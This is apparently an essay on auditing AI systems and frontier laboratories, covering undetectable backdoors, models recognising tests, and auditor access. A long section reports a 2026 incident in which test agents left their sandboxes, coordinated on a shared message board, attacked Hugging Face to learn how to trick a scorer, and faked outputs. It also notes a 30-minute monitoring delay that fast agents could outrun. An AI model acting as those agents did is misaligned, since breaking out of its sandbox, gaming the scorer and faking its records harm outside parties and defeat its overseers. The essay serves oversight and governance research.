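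In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even full access to a model cannot always reveal behaviour that its developer planted. Better tools can't remove this limit, but training records are useful because they can show who was able to change the data or the code, which an auditor may be unable to work out from the finished model.

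### Models that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently in an audit even if nobody gives the auditor false answers. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and fully control their emissions only during those tests. Researchers noticed the discrepancy after measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A language model may learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, because test questions often look artificial. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it undermines a test if the model behaves better during the test than in use.

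Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. More recent models may well have passed the human score, so its score is better read as a minimum. The study also asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked might not consider the possibility otherwise.

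There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) studied covert actions by OpenAI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Training greatly reduced these actions. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, and how much would depend on how closely that use resembles the tests.

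An auditor who has records of real use can build tests from them, so that the model has fewer signs it is being tested. For the bank's tool, that would mean replaying real CVs in their original format, at the usual rate and with the usual instructions. An auditor who can change a model's activations can suppress the patterns that seem to represent being tested and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The researchers may have missed some relevant patterns, as in other experiments on activations.

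Simple classifiers like those that score loan applications are much less likely to have this problem, because they have no general knowledge of what tests look like. Their providers can still recognise an audit and treat it differently, as Volkswagen did.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues cite research that supports this concern, in which outsiders used only ordinary queries to infer a model's properties, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation. But paying customers can already send those queries, so the risk is a weak reason to deny the same access to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

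The security objection to auditor access is much stronger when the auditor asks for a copy of the model's parameters. Anyone who stole that copy could run the model without its safeguards. A small audit firm may have weaker security than the company it audits, and each firm that holds a copy is another target. For a large language model with dangerous capabilities, the risk of theft could outweigh the value of what the auditor would learn. The risk matters less for a small CV-ranking formula, where the main loss would be commercial.

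An auditor can often get most of the benefit of internal access while the company reveals less of its model. In the lie-detection experiment, one hidden layer did nearly as well as all of them for three of the four models, so a company could share that layer's numbers and keep the parameters private. This should not become a general rule, because the layer nearest the input helped detect manipulated answers, and results for the fourth language model kept improving with deeper layers. Goyal and colleagues recommend setting access, the number of queries and computing power together for each kind of audit. An auditor checking a fairness gap might accept more queries in place of internal access, but one looking for manipulated answers should not.

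Another compromise is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. For example, it could prove that the model meets a fairness limit on given data. Godinot and colleagues note that such methods give strong guarantees but need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Like a good impact ratio, a proof of fairness would not expose the random hiring tool.

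The auditor could instead inspect the model on the company's own computers. This protects the parameters well, but it lets the company watch every query and control what appears on the screen, which is the same problem the regulators had in Japan. The auditor would need some evidence from outside the company. It could ask 300 past applicants for their CVs and results, then run the same CVs through the copy it is inspecting and compare the results. If all 300 matched and the applicants were a random sample, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the copy and the tool in use disagree on less than about 1% of such CVs. The company could not have adjusted the applicants' results for the audit, because they received them before it began.

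## Frontier laboratories' safety documents and outside reviews of them

An auditor can check the bank's tool against results that real applicants received before the audit. Reviewers of frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, more often begin with the company's own safety framework. Suppose a framework commits a company to testing each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to adding safeguards before release if the model scores above 50%. An outsider could ask three different questions about that company:

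- Compliance: did it run the test on this model, and did it add the safeguards if the score required them?
- Adequacy: can the test detect dangerous help, and is 50% a sensible limit?
- Safety: how likely is the model, with its safeguards, to help somebody cause serious harm?

A company that runs a weak test on time complies with its framework but learns little about its model. Another may break its framework by skipping a good test and still release a model that turns out to be harmless. Companies also write their own frameworks, so a company that expects to miss a commitment can rewrite it and remain compliant.

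### Reviews of compliance

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They leave the question of whether the framework itself is adequate to a separate kind of review. By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

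The proposal describes reviews of very different depth. In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm compares public documents and organisation charts with the framework, and the company then announces that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and subject experts also interview staff, read internal reports and examine code and monitoring systems. They check each commitment separately. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

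After either review, the company could truthfully announce that independent reviewers had assessed its compliance. The minimalist review is weak evidence even of compliance, because an organisation chart shows who should run the biological test but not whether anyone ran it. The comprehensive review could establish that the company ran the test and acted on the score, but not that the test can detect a dangerous model.

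Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to improve behaviour. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Reviewers also create security risks. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

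METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, traced an unexplained rise in model use to a researcher's personal cloud machine, from which an intruder had stolen an access key (METR, 2026). METR and its security consultant found no other compromise, but METR tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials and data.

METR's published reviews address safety more than compliance. In February 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to an AI-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. It worried that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected. A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic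 ran those tests without raising either concern.

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which of that evidence METR made public. This arrangement lets reviewers use evidence they can't publish, but outsiders can't check the conclusions against that evidence.

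### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research released their own findings the same day. Greenblatt (2026) summarises these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

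OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model can do to the outside world. This isolation was especially important because, to measure the models' capabilities, OpenAI tested them without some of the safeguards that protect its public products.

| Intended isolation | What the August reports found |
| --- | --- |
| Agents in most tests work separately | Agents began leaving each other messages in May. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board. |
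| Agents in many environments have no internet access | Agents first reached the internet in late May. They did so again in July, after OpenAI had made repairs. |
| Sandboxes limit effects on the outside world | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. |

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after an outage, and later made repairs and restarted the tests. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or realise how important the agents' communication was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

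This was primarily a failure of documented safeguards. A file written in June that described the agents as isolated would have been false, even if its author believed it. A reviewer could have discovered this by comparing the file with the network traffic, or by having a specialist try to break the isolation, without knowing how the model made decisions. Working isolation would also have contained the agents whether their decision logic was good or bad.

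The isolation tests also had to cover attacks by the model itself because these agents, unlike ordinary programs, looked for an internet connection when they didn't have one. Checking that the connection was switched off would have shown little about what the agents could do after days of trying.

### What the agents' choices reveal

The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. According to Greenblatt, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They could already get the answers by cheating but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking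 Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but continued.

Most of the trouble involved tasks that the agents could not solve. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. This could be a sign of brittle decision logic, if an agent breaks the rules only when it can't solve a task. But agents that solve a task finish sooner, so the stuck agents had more time to find the board. Rerunning the same tasks with a time limit, or with permission to give up, would help separate these explanations.

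Some evidence also suggests that the agents were exploitable. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. An outsider who could post messages where the agents would read them might have been able to steer the agents in the same way, as in prompt injection.

These findings come mostly from one model, running with reduced safeguards on tests that asked it to hack. They don't establish how often OpenAI's public products would behave this way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not examine how well any safeguards worked, so their findings neither support nor contradict that claim.

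### Three investigators and six days

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the inquiry. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

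The inquiry covered almost entirely the week from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The earlier incidents during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. The inquiry therefore could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework or whether the framework was adequate.

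The investigators also could not run the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could not change one condition, such as giving the agents permission to stop, and see whether the model still made the same choice. They did have about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, so they could read what the agents wrote before they acted.

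More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked. The faked outputs the investigators saw were obvious trials, and the investigators found no sign that agents had altered the original records behind the transcripts that week. But an auditor who relies on automatic logs has to consider whether the system under review could change them.

OpenAI's right to remove information seems to have done little damage in this case. In the report's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, but readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI supplied the AI used for the analysis, worth about $400,000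 at OpenAI's usual prices.

The investigators used AI because they had too little time to read everything themselves. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case the AI failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught and reported this mistake, but they could not have checked every summary in six days.

The investigators showed some independence by publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI and disclosing what they had not examined. Some of the forum's readers therefore went too far in concluding that nobody should call the inquiry independent. Greenblatt praises the release of transcripts to outsiders as an excellent precedent. But OpenAI chose the investigators, the period and the questions, and it could decline to invite them next time.

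The law did not require more. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on a real company. It concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents were in an evaluation at the time. On 25 November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still described the six-day inquiry as the only outside investigation.

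The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one and investigate the most serious in depth. Investigators would ask what motivated the behaviour and how training produced that motivation. Answering these questions about decision logic would probably require access to the model and its training records.

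### Duties with no named owner

OpenAI's May warning did not reach the people who needed it in July. The month before the attack, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, had looked for weaknesses in how laboratories divide responsibility for safety. Their paper, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used methods that engineers developed for industries such as aviation.

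They combined public documents from several companies into a description of one typical laboratory that uses AI agents to write its code. For each safety measure, they asked who carries it out, what that person can do and how they learn whether it worked. They found about 50 gaps. The documents contained plenty of detail on technical controls such as sandboxes and code review. But they named nobody to carry out four important duties:

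- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries of them
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

The documents named someone who can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but no one with the matching power to reduce its use. A company organised that way could find it easier to expand a risky deployment than to end one.

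Someone inside the companies may hold these duties even if the documents don't say who, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson said that the leaders responsible for this work reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), so an outsider reading the company's documents could not have known who had the job.

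Naming an owner might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That person would also have needed to receive the May warning, understand it and have the authority to stop the tests. But if the owner is named publicly, a reviewer can at least ask them what they knew and what they did.

The published numbers on monitoring need similar scrutiny. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI reports that an AI monitor reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of roughly 30 minutes. That coverage is excellent, but an agent that can do damage in five minutes will have finished before the review begins. At Anthropic, staff see what automated filters select, and they read about 30 summaries a week.

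The analysis uses a composite laboratory, so any given gap may not apply to a particular company. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts might divide the duties differently. They recommend further disclosure. Help Net Security describes a two-level plan in which companies publish summary figures and give the full operating data to a trusted auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

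### Testing whether staff understand the research

A named owner is of little use if that person doesn't understand the work they approve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes auditing whether the people responsible for that code can still explain it.

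An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study the code, results and decision records. The auditor would then call in the staff responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff would have to explain what they built, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. Each important aspect would need at least one person who understands it well enough and who already did when the team approved the work.

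The auditor would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until its staff fixed the problem. A whole unit could lose its authority to release anything after repeated failures. Individual employees would face no punishment, because fear of blame would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

A company could not audit every piece of research, so auditors would sample it at random. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure about 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to about 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. The proposal therefore works best against a widespread loss of understanding. To find a single badly understood component, auditors would need other clues, such as a large change that nobody discussed.

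Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that human reviewers were paying less attention in more than 2,000 open-source repositories. From early 2024 to mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on code with signs of AI use and by 54% on other code. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor's output grew to about 2.8 times its earlier level. Writing the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code would lower the rate by about 64%, so reviewers may be working as hard as before but on far more code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has fewer obvious faults. Open-source projects may differ from work inside the laboratories.

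Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. The audits also deliberately exclude a model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, which are central to its decision logic, because no one in the industry can reliably explain them. A team could therefore pass by explaining very well how it trained a model whose decisions remain opaque. The audit would still help if it revealed that a team had trained a model on data nobody had looked at.

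### Access and independence

Comprehension audits need auditors who spend months inside a company. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute to promote this kind of outside audit. He and more than 30 other specialists proposed four AI Assurance Levels. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support international treaties.

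As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, auditors at Level 2 and above would work with a company for months, examine its systems and management, and interview staff. The Hugging Face inquiry involved conversations with staff and access to unusually sensitive transcripts, but it lasted only six days and covered one week of events. The levels would help customers distinguish such an inquiry from a full audit, but they would not guarantee accurate results, since a careless auditor can do poor work even with months of excellent access.

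In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his commitment on 12 September, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts and would announce details in the coming weeks. Evaluators who work inside a company should learn more than visitors do, but they may also find it harder to criticise people they work with every day. A company that invites them voluntarily can also end the arrangement.

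### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired for warning that researchers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

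Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three fired researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon outside auditors.

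OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that the researchers' letter does not mention. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and repeated the promise to embed outside assessors.

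The public evidence can't settle this. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or which rules they broke, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers' accounts are more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule while doing work that managers had encouraged.

The dispute could affect outside reviews whichever account is correct. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as a practical obstacle to compliance reviews. An employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job might answer the next reviewer's questions more cautiously. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in protecting sensitive information, as the theft of METR's key shows. A written rule on what staff may tell reviewers, agreed before an audit starts, would protect both employees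 and the company.

### Licensed verifiers and credit ratings

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license private organisations to check AI companies. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, describes and criticises the plan in the opinion article *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. According to Scholl, a government would set standards for outcomes and license the verifiers. Developers could choose to take part, and those certified by a verifier would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

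Freedman argues that this would separate technical facts from political decisions about what to do with them. Private organisations can also often hire specialists faster than a government agency, and competition would give verifiers a reason to invent better tests. Outcome standards would address whether a model is safe, which a review of the company's compliance with its own framework does not.

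Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict. The agencies had government approval, and any punishment for bad ratings would come years later and was unlikely to threaten their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to offer developers the fastest and cheapest check that meets the minimum standard.

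An invented example shows how the incentives could work. A verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer, which will leave if it doesn't get a certificate. The verifier doubts that the developer's new model is safe. If it approves the model anyway, there is a 2% chance that a disaster will cost it a licence worth $100 million:

expected cost of approving = 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

cost of refusing = $5 million

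A verifier that cared only about money would approve. If a regulator assigned verifiers at random and made the developer pay regardless of the verdict, a verifier would lose no money by refusing approval and would have a reason to be strict. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. This is a real drawback, but a regulator could preserve some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose tests find the most serious faults.

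The comparison with credit ratings is strongest for verifiers that clients choose and pay, as in the Delve allegations. It applies less well to METR, which took no fee for the Hugging Face inquiry but still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Paying evaluators from a common fund, which Anthropic has endorsed, would end their dependence on companies' fees, but they would still need companies' permission unless a law gave them a right of access.

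California took a first step in autumn 2026, when its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and on what should count as an adequate audit. Companies and customers can use the register to find evaluators, and the standards can exclude some conflicts of interest. Neither law requires a laboratory to give evaluators access, which makes the experts' question about compulsory evaluators especially important.

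Other governments are also adding requirements. Bodkin and colleagues say that rules including 2026 measures in Illinois and New York and the EU's Code of Practice are leading laboratories to adopt more formal processes. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations often do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it. Compulsory access would at least let a determined evaluator do more than the minimum, whether or not the company wanted to invite them again.
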